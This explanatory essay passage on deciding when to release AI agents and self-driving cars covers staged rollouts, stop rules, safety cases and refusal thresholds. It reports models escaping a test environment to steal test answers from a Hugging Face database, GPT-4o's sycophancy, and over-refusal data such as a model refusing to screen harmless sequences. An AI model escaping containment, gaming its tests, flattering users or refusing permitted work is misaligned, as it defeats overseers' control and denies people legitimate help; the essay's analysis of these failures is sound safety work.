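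| Purpose | Criterion | What Waymo examines |
|---|---|---|
| Sound design | System safety | Hazards from faults, gaps in the specification and foreseeable misuse |
| | Cybersecurity | How feasible an attack is and how much harm it could do |
| | Verification and validation | Whether each requirement has passed its checks |
| Good driving | Collision avoidance testing | Conflicts that other road users cause, compared with a reference model of driving |
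| | Predicted collision risk | Collisions per million miles at each severity, compared with human drivers |
| | Impeded progress | Improper stops, slow driving and stranded cars |
| | Rules of the road | Test scores and rates of violations |
| | Vulnerable road users | Behaviour near pedestrians, cyclists, scooter riders and motorcyclists |
| Few severe failures | High-severity assessment | Coverage of scenarios with a high potential for injury, and performance in them |
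| | Conservative severity estimates | The worst plausible outcome of each bug |
| Control of open problems | Risk management | Whether staff resolve the more serious risks on time |
| | Field safety | New problems on the road, which can lead Waymo to suspend service |

Rating bugs by their worst plausible outcome matters because most bugs do no harm when they first appear. If a simulated car brakes late for a traffic cone, nobody gets hurt, but the same bug could kill a child. Some of the other criteria, such as whether engineers have completed every planned hazard analysis, measure work done instead of performance. They are useful, but meeting them doesn't show that the failure rate is low.

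Each criterion has an owner, who recommends a target and later reports on how the new release performed. A steering committee of senior technical and management staff reviews the reports and drafts a recommendation, and a safety board decides. The same people set or reconfirm the targets before each round of evaluation.

The board also decides how Waymo may use the release. It can exclude conditions such as denser fog, cap the fleet's total mileage, divide the mileage among cities and set the pace of the rollout. A mileage cap limits the harm even when the failure rate is uncertain. If the evidence rules out only rates above one serious crash per five million miles, a cap of one million miles keeps the expected number of serious crashes at or below 0.2.

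Favarò and colleagues publish no target values. They argue that industry and regulators first have to agree on what to measure. Until they do, outsiders can't tell how demanding Waymo's targets are.

No single criterion decides the outcome either. Single events have blocked or restricted deployments, but the paper describes the overall judgment as qualitative, with no formal ranking of the criteria. This flexibility is a sensible response to chance failures, but it loses some of the protection of setting targets in advance, because a board that is keen to release can find reasons to accept a missed target. Waymo could reduce this risk by recording every missed target and the reason for accepting it.

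### Safety cases and reviews at AI developers

A safety case breaks one broad claim into narrower claims that evidence can support. The airline's broad claim might be that its agent is safe enough to handle refunds for 10% of customers until the end of March. It could rest on these claims:

- The agent pays a wrong refund at most once in 10,000 sessions. The evidence is 30,000 clean replayed sessions and the grader's measured detection rate.
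- Those sessions resemble the ones the agent will handle. The evidence is a comparison of languages, currencies and types of request.
- The agent can't delete an account without an identity check. The evidence is the deletion tool's code and attempts to get around it.
- Staff can stop the agent within five minutes. The evidence is a timed drill.

A list of test scores would probably omit the claim about resemblance, but the refund figure is useless without it. Writing out the argument gives a reviewer something specific to challenge. Waymo's *Safe to Deploy* describes a similar use of the company's safety case, which serves to challenge its evaluation methods as well as document them.

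Developers of frontier models (the most capable general-purpose models) are at an earlier stage. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described safety cases as an aspiration and acknowledged how hard it is to make them as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* notes that OpenAI's guidelines cover only reinforcement learning (training that rewards a model for good results), not use of the model by staff or the public.

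OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) divides a model's life into research, use by employees and release to customers, and requires a safety review before a model advances. During research, OpenAI relies mainly on isolation and monitoring, and frontier models train without live internet access. Once a model reaches employees, they can give it access to more of the internet, the company's code and its internal messages, according to IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a Chinese summary of the document. At that stage, OpenAI relies more on the model's good behaviour and on real-time monitoring. OpenAI says it held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model needed more time to meet the company's standards.

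The review before staff use is justified because an agent that can reach other people's systems can expose them to harm well before release. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* reports that in July 2026 OpenAI disclosed two incidents involving models that the public had never been able to use. In one, models escaped from a test environment and broke into a database at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI tools. The database contained the answers to their test.

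Like Waymo, OpenAI separates advice from decisions. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, and the company's leaders, overseen by a board committee, accept or reject the recommendation. The group works from two reports, one on whether a model has crossed a dangerous capability threshold and one on its safeguards, according to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Tightens AI Safeguards Following Hugging Face Incident* reports that by August 2026 OpenAI was planning to revise the framework.

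Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework both started from the idea that more dangerous capabilities call for stronger safeguards. Twelve companies had published such documents by late 2025, when *Evaluating AI Providers’ Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed them against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation. These documents concern catastrophic risks, so an airline can't use them to judge how often a model will pay a wrong refund, and a model can pass a review under them while behaving badly in millions of ordinary conversations.

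### How a sycophantic model got through

According to OpenAI's post-mortem, the company released the sycophantic GPT-4o update in April 2025 because it gave more weight to good test results and a favourable user trial than to some expert testers' doubts.

The company's rules made that outcome likely. Its safety tests could block a launch, but they mostly covered direct harm by malicious users. It used tests of hallucination and deception more to track progress than to stop a release. It had no test for sycophancy, so it weighed measured benefits against a doubt it had no data on.

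When a tester is uneasy about a release, it is better to turn the doubt into a test before launching. Letting any tester's unease block a release would stop many good releases. OpenAI's staff had already been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o, so they could have written prompts that invited flattery and compared the old and new models' replies.

If OpenAI's early explanation of the cause is right, approving each change to the model separately would not have been enough. The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including a new training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Together they may have weakened the main reward, which had been keeping sycophancy in check.

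The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone on Friday. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's standing instructions to reduce the harm. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. OpenAI took about three days to recognise the problem, but the partial stage of the rollout lasted only one. If OpenAI had limited the update to 5% of users over the weekend, it would have received fewer complaints, but far fewer people would have used the flawed model.

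Afterwards OpenAI promised to treat hallucination, deception, and problems with reliability or personality as possible reasons to block a launch, even when the user trial looks good and the only evidence of a problem is a rough measure or a tester's opinion. It also began adding sycophancy tests to its release process and planned an early trial for users who volunteer to give feedback. The promise about testers' opinions is the most important, because there will also be no test for the next failure that nobody has thought to check for.

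### How large the next stage should be

A *staged rollout* is release to a growing share of users or places, with checks between the steps. The rule of three gives a way to size the steps. After *n* clean sessions, the failure rate could still be as high as 3/n, so a next stage of *m* sessions could bring about this many failures:

possible failures ≈ m × 3/n

The airline has 30,000 clean replayed sessions:

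| Next stage | Sessions | Expected failures if the rate is at the bound |
|---|---|---|
| As large as the test | 30,000 | 3 |
| Ten times as large | 300,000 | 30 |
| A full year of traffic | 10 million | 1,000 |

If the stage of 30,000 is also clean, the airline has 60,000 clean sessions, and a next stage of 60,000 again risks about three failures. The airline would reach ten million sessions during the ninth stage if it doubled its total each time. If each stage were instead ten times as large as all earlier sessions combined, it would get there during the third stage, but would risk about 30 failures per stage. Thirty failures may be acceptable if each is a wrong refund that staff can correct.

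A failure reduces the number of sessions the next stage can have. With one failure in 60,000 sessions, the upper bound on the failure rate is 4.7/60,000, or about one in 12,600, so a stage that risks three failures at that rate can have only about 38,000 sessions.

The airline can run the same number of sessions quickly with many customers or slowly with a few. At 27,400 sessions a day, a stage of 30,000 takes about a day with all customers, 11 days with 10% of them and 110 days with 1%. The slower version is safer when failures take time to come to light:

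sessions before the alarm = sessions per day × share of customers × days until someone notices

If customers typically take ten days to notice a wrong refund, the agent will handle another 274,000 sessions in that time at full release, but only 13,700 if it receives 5% of sessions.

The calculation assumes that the next customers resemble the previous ones. Companies often start with employees or volunteers, who may be more patient and have simpler requests. Their sessions can reveal failures, but they are weak evidence of the failure rate among ordinary customers. A random 5% of customers gives better evidence. If the airline adds foreign currencies at the fourth stage, it starts with no clean foreign-currency sessions, however many clean sessions it has in total.

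Each stage also lets the airline compare its forecasts from replayed conversations with what happens. Wrongful deletions are too rare to test this way, so the airline should keep relying on identity checks and reversible deletions throughout the rollout.

### Stop rules and rollback

A *stop rule* states in advance what will halt a rollout. One wrongful deletion is a reasonable trigger, because the agent should almost never cause one. For milder failures, a single event is too sensitive, and the airline has to choose a number. Here its limit for wrong refunds is one in 10,000, and the stage has 30,000 sessions. The figures are the chances that the rule halts the stage:

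| Stop at | Agent at half the limit | Agent at the limit | Agent at three times the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 failures | 19% | 58% | 99% |
| 5 failures | 2% | 18% | 95% |
| 7 failures | 0.1% | 3% | 79% |

Stopping at five failures seems a fair compromise, because it rarely interrupts a good agent and nearly always catches a poor one. Staff should stop at the fifth failure, even if the stage hasn't ended.

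The rule also has to cover unconfirmed alerts. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's approach for internal training and testing. If a team can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert about a likely breach of a critical security boundary is false, OpenAI expects it to pause the affected activity. This makes pausing the default. If continuing were the default, a dangerous process could keep running while people argued about an ambiguous alert. The monitoring adds an estimated 20% to the computing cost of running the models it covers.

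A stop rule needs a condition for starting again. On 11 and 19 April 2026, six Waymo cars in Phoenix drove past ramp-closure signs into construction zones, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its service identified and responded to closures. On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area drove between cones into lanes under construction. This time Waymo kept the restrictions until it had found and addressed the root causes. It began updating the software on 16 June and began resuming freeway service on 25 June. The April condition was better suited to closures Waymo knew about in advance than to a car's failure to recognise cones.

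*Rollback* means returning to the previous version. It is often the fastest remedy if the operator has kept the old version ready to run. OpenAI still needed about a day, partly to avoid causing new problems during the switch. Rollback also doesn't undo what the new version has already done. If the airline's agent has paid 40 wrong refunds, the airline also needs a log to find and reverse each payment.

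### Waymo and the school buses

US drivers generally have to stop for a school bus that is flashing its red lights. In August 2025 Waymo released software that used a new method to predict what other road users would do. Its cars already had a feature that made them avoid blocking buses and other priority vehicles. With the new predictions, some cars stopped for a school bus, wrongly calculated that they were in the way, and drove on while the lights were still flashing or the bus's stop arm was out. Waymo reported in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) that the older feature had not caused this before the update.

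Waymo deployed the release broadly in mid-September, and the first event it knows of occurred on 22 September. The earlier, smaller stages had evidently not revealed the problem, possibly because a car can drive thousands of miles without meeting a stopped school bus, and a stage during the school holidays would include hardly any such encounters. To test for this kind of failure, the operator should count encounters with school buses rather than miles driven.

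According to NHTSA's file *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), the agency opened an investigation on 17 October after media reports. Waymo's engineers found the cause that month, and the company installed a fix between 5 and 17 November. In December it recalled the software in 3,067 vehicles. Waymo knew of 12 police or traffic citations and no collisions.

The Austin school district had recorded 19 violations, five of them after Waymo wrote on 5 November to reassure it about software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. Those five are weak evidence against the fix, since some cars didn't receive it until 17 November. A further incident on 1 December is stronger evidence because it happened after that date. Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025) reports that the district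 asked Waymo to stay away from schools at pick-up and drop-off times until it could ensure that its cars would obey the law. Waymo's own approval process allows for limits on place and time, but the district said that Waymo refused, according to CBT News' *Waymo issues software recall after 19 illegal school bus passings in Texas*.

On 12 January 2026 another Waymo car passed a school bus in Austin, this time after a human gave it a wrong answer. The car had stopped and sent a remote assistant in Michigan a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant answered "No", and the car drove on, according to preliminary findings in *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) by the NTSB, the US accident investigation agency. Five other vehicles also passed the bus. Changing the driving software's priorities could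 not have prevented this failure, because it came from the human safeguard.

On 9 November 2026 NHTSA opened a *recall query*, an inquiry into whether a recall worked, covering 2,895 Waymo vehicles. Most of the incidents it is reviewing happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. NHTSA has not yet determined whether the recall worked or what caused these incidents. They may have several causes, including some the recall did not address.

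Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March. This is evidence of progress, because at the autumn 2025 rate of 12 citations in about seven weeks, it would have received roughly 30 in the school weeks since March. But a citation requires someone to record the violation and issue a ticket, so the cars may have committed violations that were never cited. Waymo would make a stronger case by reporting how many stopped school buses its cars encountered and how many they illegally passed. If the cars had been passing one in 1,000 before the fix, Waymo would need about 30,000 encounters without a failure to show that the rate had fallen below one in 10,000.

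### Letting outsiders check

Everyone who approves a release at Waymo or OpenAI works for the company or sits on a board connected to it. Critics object that people whose employer gains from a release will tend to read doubtful evidence favourably. Separate tiers of approval help, but the people in every tier share that interest. The sycophancy case partly supports the objection, although it looks more like OpenAI trusted the numbers too much than acted in bad faith.

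Independent review is the usual remedy, and its value depends on what the reviewers can see. In September 2026 OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators "employee-like access", following a similar pledge by Anthropic. On 16 November OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire that allow a level of access few outsiders have ever had. Depending on the assessment, they can receive unreleased models, source code, training data and monitoring records, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

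Assessors still have much less access than an employee. Researchers complained in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that some can talk freely only to pre-approved staff. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR that conversations with employees help reviewers find their blind spots. In the GPT-4o case, the most useful warning was an informal opinion of the kind such conversations can bring out. OpenAI replied that no standards for these assessments exist yet, that it expects to deepen the arrangements, and that assessors can ask to speak to other staff.

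Under the publication terms, Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. OpenAI may ask for confidential details to be removed, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how any removals or refusals limit its conclusions. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the programme but points out that none of the four assessments checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Transluce's first assessment lasts only six weeks. Both sides intend to hold a second in early 2027 that would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

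Outsiders are in a stronger position when they have their own evidence. Austin's school buses carry cameras that record vehicles passing them, so the district could count violations without asking Waymo for data. The airline's customers have bank statements that show what the agent refunded. An operator that invites reports based on such evidence and publishes the totals lets outsiders check its release decisions without access to its offices, but only for failures visible outside the company.

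## What caution costs and how much is enough

Every safeguard that stops failures also stops or delays some good work. The airline's checks delay correct refunds as well as wrong ones, and customers keep waiting for staff during each extra month of testing. Whether that is worth accepting depends on how the harm from failures compares with the harm from holding up good work.

### When to block an output

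Suppose a filter examines each output before it takes effect and estimates the probability p that it is harmful. Releasing a harmful output costs H, and blocking a harmless one costs B. The expected cost is p × H for releasing the output and (1 − p) × B for blocking it, so blocking is cheaper when:

p × H > (1 − p) × B

p > B / (H + B)

If the airline counts a wrongful deletion as 1,000 times as bad as a needless block, then H = 1,000 and B = 1, and it should block any deletion with more than a 0.1% chance of being wrong. The filter will then block some deletions that are 99.8% likely to be correct. If the two mistakes were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%.

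The airline rarely knows H exactly. If H is equally likely to be 100 or 10,000, the airline should use the average, 5,050, because the expected loss from a release is proportional to H. The threshold then falls to 0.02%. If the airline instead averaged the thresholds for the two values, it would get 0.5%, which is 25 times too lenient.

A small chance of disaster can dominate this average. If the airline is 99% sure that H is 1,000 but sees a 1% chance that it is a million, the average is about 11,000 and the threshold falls to 0.009%. This is a good reason for strict filters where the worst case is a biological weapon. It also lets people justify almost any restriction by adding a speculative catastrophe to the calculation, so whoever sets the threshold should publish the value of H they used.

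### Refusals and false alarms

Averaged over all users, filtering can be a very small burden. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a filter that Anthropic ran on real Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic for a month from December 2025. It refused 0.05% of queries, including any that deserved refusal. If allowing a real harm is 1,000 times as bad as refusing a harmless query, those refusals are worthwhile overall when about one in 1,000 prevents real harm.

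Refusals of ordinary medical questions are also rare. *HealMed* (2026) found that GPT-5.4 refused 0.06% of them across nine languages. The older GPT-4o refused 0.44% overall, but 1.5% in Swahili, 2% in Zulu and none in English. The Swahili and Zulu rates reflect only six and eight refusals out of 400 answers per language, but they suggest that an average can hide which users are refused more often.

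False alarms affect specialists much more than other users. An earlier Anthropic filter wrongly flagged 1.5% of easier chemistry questions and 26% of expert-level ones, according to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). Larger versions of the filter generally made fewer such mistakes, so part of the problem was the filter's limited ability to interpret the chemistry.

*RefusalBench* (Weidener, Brkić and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on 141 prompts about protein design. Each matched set of three prompts described the same kind of task for a harmless human protein, a protein from a dangerous pathogen, and either a toxin or a protein from one of the most tightly controlled pathogens. Refusal rates ranged from under 1% to about 95%. The odds of refusal were about 21 times as high for requests sent through Anthropic's API as for the rest. Nearly all of Anthropic's refusals cited safety policy,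 which the researchers take as a sign of standard templates rather than case-by-case reasoning.

More refusals did not reliably mean better judgment. The researchers subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the riskiest ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 79 percentage points, but ranked seventh in overall refusals. The difference for Opus 4.7 was 65% smaller than for earlier versions, and it was no better at detecting the riskiest requests. Both models refused all 15 openly harmful requests in a separate check. The extra refusals therefore produced no visible safety benefit on this test, although they might help against people who disguise their requests.

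Caution can even stop a model from doing a safety task. *BioFirewall* (2026) asked models to screen biological sequences for hazards. Claude Sonnet 5 refused to assess 94 of 200 sequences, including 37 of the 100 harmless ones, while the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 refused none. A laboratory could treat each refusal as an alarm, but it would then have to investigate at least 37% of harmless sequences.

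Anthropic accepted a high rate of false alarms when it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Asking "What is protein?" was enough to switch a user to a less capable model, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen*. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that the company blocked almost all biology queries because misuse could be catastrophic. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone by weeks or months.

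The threshold formula supports that choice for casual questions, because H was potentially enormous and B was small, since the user still got an answer from the other model. In August Anthropic retrained the filter, which cut these switches by about 85%. If the new filter catches the same dangerous requests, most of the original switches were false alarms. Drug developers still can't use Fable 5 for much of their work, and for them B may be a delayed treatment.

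### When a cautious stop causes harm

A car that stops out of caution can block other vehicles, whereas a chatbot that refuses a request usually gets in no one else's way, so Waymo includes impeded progress in its release criteria. Favarò and colleagues explain that the company sets target rates for it, looks at stops near high-speed routes and delays to other vehicles, and estimates how much this behaviour adds to the collision rate.

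On 20 December 2025 a fire at a substation cut power to nearly a third of San Francisco. Waymo's cars treat dark traffic lights as four-way stops, but they sometimes ask a person to confirm that it is safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) reports that the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but a spike in requests created a backlog that left some cars waiting. Waymo had introduced the confirmations "out of an abundance of caution" when its fleet was smaller.

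*Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026) describes the effects. The 829 Waymo cars in the area made 1,593 stops of more than two minutes. Most eventually drove on, but staff or emergency workers had to retrieve cars in at least 63 cases, according to SFCTA, the county's transportation authority. One stopped car delayed an ambulance by 40 minutes, and others obstructed firefighters at two fires. Emergency dispatchers called Waymo's hotline 31 times and spent most of their time on those calls on hold. The city acknowledges that the effects of the stopped cars are hard to separate from those of the outage itself.

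The confirmations caused little delay only while few cars needed them at once. Suppose remote staff can answer 20 requests a minute and normally receive five. If an outage raises the number to 40, the queue grows by 20 a minute, and after an hour a new request has to wait another hour. This backlog raises B, the harm of a pause in the threshold formula. If a wrong crossing counts as 1,000 units of harm and a brief pause as 1, a car should ask for help when its chance of error exceeds 0.1%. If a backlog raises the harm of a pause to 100, the threshold becomes 9%.

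Cars can also block one another. Stanford's Center for Internet and Society points out that staff may have to free particular cars before others can move, which is difficult if the system treats each car separately. An evaluator who tested one car at one dark signal would have missed both problems.

Waymo responded by giving its cars information about outages so that they can cross dark signals more decisively. This change relaxes a safeguard, so it needs evidence too. Even if none of the 7,000 crossings went wrong, they would rule out only failure rates above about one in 2,300, and some of those cars had waited for a person's confirmation before crossing.

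### RAND's case for releasing early

Delay has a cost as well, if the system would have prevented harm. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes a study by Nidhi Kalra and David Groves, who modelled US road deaths in 500 possible futures. In none of them did waiting for nearly perfect cars save more lives in the long run. Two of the futures illustrate the argument:

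| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | Nearly perfect, or about 90% safer |
| Time to reach 80% of miles driven | 40 years | 30 years |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

Most of the gain from releasing automated cars early comes from people adopting them sooner and from the cars improving faster once they are in wide use. In the early-release scenario, the cars are 90% safer by 2035, five years before cars go on sale in the other scenario. The 10% safety advantage of the first cars contributes very little. About 37,000 people died on US roads in 2016, so if automated cars replaced 1% of that driving, a 10% improvement would save about 37 lives a year.

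These are assumptions. RAND says its model calculates the deaths that follow from a user's assumptions and does not predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast safety will improve. If developers can learn nearly as much from simulation and small fleets, waiting leads to far fewer additional deaths.

Kalra warned that a crash involving even a fairly safe automated car could damage public trust and cause a backlash that halts the industry, and concluded that the right time to release probably lies between "just better than average" and "nearly perfect". A rough estimate from the two futures is that early release would still save more lives on average unless the chance of a backlash exceeded 47%. This assumes that a backlash would prevent early release from saving any lives until 2070, and that a late release carries no such risk. A temporary halt would have to be even more likely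 for waiting to save more lives.

The total number of deaths also doesn't show who dies. Koopman, in *How Safe Is Really "Safe Enough" for Autonomous Vehicles?*, imagines that US road deaths fall from 40,000 to 10,000 a year, but every victim is a child hit by a speeding automated car on a school crossing. Few people would call that a success. Koopman proposes that a car meet several separate limits, including no substantial increase in risk for any identifiable group. Early release also puts today's road users at risk for the benefit of future ones.

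A claim that an automated car is "10% safer" than human drivers can mislead. In *Breaking the Tyranny of Net Risk Metrics for Automated Vehicle Safety*, Koopman and Widen (2024) describe a hypothetical car whose whole advantage comes from automatic emergency braking, which many older cars lack. The car is more dangerous with its automated driver on than with a person driving it. A fair comparison would be with human drivers whose cars also have automatic emergency braking.

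Irreversible harm is often a reason to wait, but it is a weaker one when people also die during the delay, as they do in crashes caused by human drivers. The case for waiting is stronger when a release could do great damage before anyone can withdraw it. Koopman and Widen named faulty updates and large power outages as events that could cause many severe crashes at once. A small release that the operator can stop quickly limits this danger while still providing experience.

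Waymo has followed that middle course, and its reported safety improvement is far greater than 10%. Changing Lanes' *Ten Times Safer* argues that it is reasonable to ask for a tenfold improvement over human drivers. By Waymo's figures, its cars would meet that standard for serious-injury crashes (a 94% reduction, or about 17 times safer) but not for injury crashes overall (an 82% reduction, or 5.6 times safer). The effect on deaths is still unsettled. Koopman told The New Republic, in *Waymos Aren’t Going to Solve Traffic Deaths*, that Waymo would need a billion miles to judge it.

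### How safety margins pile up

A demand for a tenfold improvement is visible, but margins are harder to judge when several teams add them separately. Suppose the airline's limit is one wrong refund in 10,000 sessions, and its best estimate for the agent is one in a million. Three teams each multiply the estimate by ten: the grading team in case the grader misses failures, the simulation team because real tools may behave differently, and the forecasting team because customers may change. Together, these margins raise the estimate to one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit.

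Each step is defensible, but the reported rate is now one in 1,000, which is ten times the limit. To pass, the agent would need an estimated rate of one in ten million, which is 1,000 times better than the limit, although nobody chose that margin. Worst-case priors and forecasts that tend to be too high can add further margins that don't appear in the total.

Multiplying the margins assumes that all three estimates are badly wrong in the same direction at once. Suppose each tenfold margin is a 95% upper limit on that team's error, and the errors are independent and follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale. The combined 95% margin is then:

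10^√(1² + 1² + 1²) = 10^1.73 ≈ 54

The agent's upper limit becomes about one in 18,500, within the airline's limit. The thousandfold margin corresponds to about 99.8% confidence, which the airline might want for wrongful deletions but probably not for refunds that staff can correct.

Each team should report its best estimate and its uncertainty without adding a margin. Whoever approves the release can then combine these reports and add one margin based on the severity of the failure. This works only if the teams are honest about how their errors are related. If all three used the same unrepresentative sessions, their errors could rise together, and the combined margin should be closer to 1,000.

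A large margin can still be a reasonable substitute for expensive measurement. Koopman and Widen note that the death rate per mile differs about fivefold between the safest and most dangerous types of road in Pennsylvania. If a car is far more than ten times safer than human drivers, the comparison may not need a detailed correction for such differences. But a rule that requires so large a margin also rejects cars that are only three times safer.

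### When to test more and when to limit use

More testing is worth doing only if the result could change the decision. Suppose the airline thinks there is a 90% chance that its agent pays one wrong refund in 100,000 sessions and a 10% chance that it pays one in 1,000. Each wrong refund costs €100, the airline expects ten million sessions a year, and the agent would save €400,000 a year in staff time. After refund errors, the airline would gain €390,000 a year at the lower error rate and lose €600,000 a year at the higher one.

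Without a test, the airline should release the agent, because the expected gain is €291,000. A perfect test would avoid the 10% chance of losing €600,000, so it would be worth €60,000. If the airline runs 3,000 sessions and releases the agent only if it sees no failures, the test is worth about €47,000, after accounting for the 3% of good agents that it rejects. Further testing can add at most €13,000. If the agent is good, a month's delay costs €32,500, so the airline should run the 3,000-session test and skip the longer one.

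The calculation is different for wrongful deletions, because no affordable test can show that they are rare enough. Testing also doesn't make the agent safer unless someone fixes or restricts the agent in response to the results. Cutting the agent's traffic by 90% immediately reduces the expected number of deletions tenfold, though it also gives up 90% of the benefit. Ten times as much testing would only lower the upper bound on the estimated deletion rate.

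Narrowly limiting what an agent can do can remove more risk than years of testing, at a lower cost. If 10,000 customers a year ask to close an account, the airline can send all of them to staff and take the deletion tool away from the agent. At €5 per conversation, this costs €50,000 a year and leaves the agent available for 99.9% of sessions. The limit is the better choice unless closing accounts is the agent's main purpose.

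Anthropic's biology filter was also narrow, since people could use Fable 5 for other work while the company improved the filter. Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals more permissive safeguards on its Mythos, Opus and Sonnet models. Verification should reduce the chance that a request is malicious, and needless refusals harm these users most, so under the threshold formula Anthropic should block less of their work.
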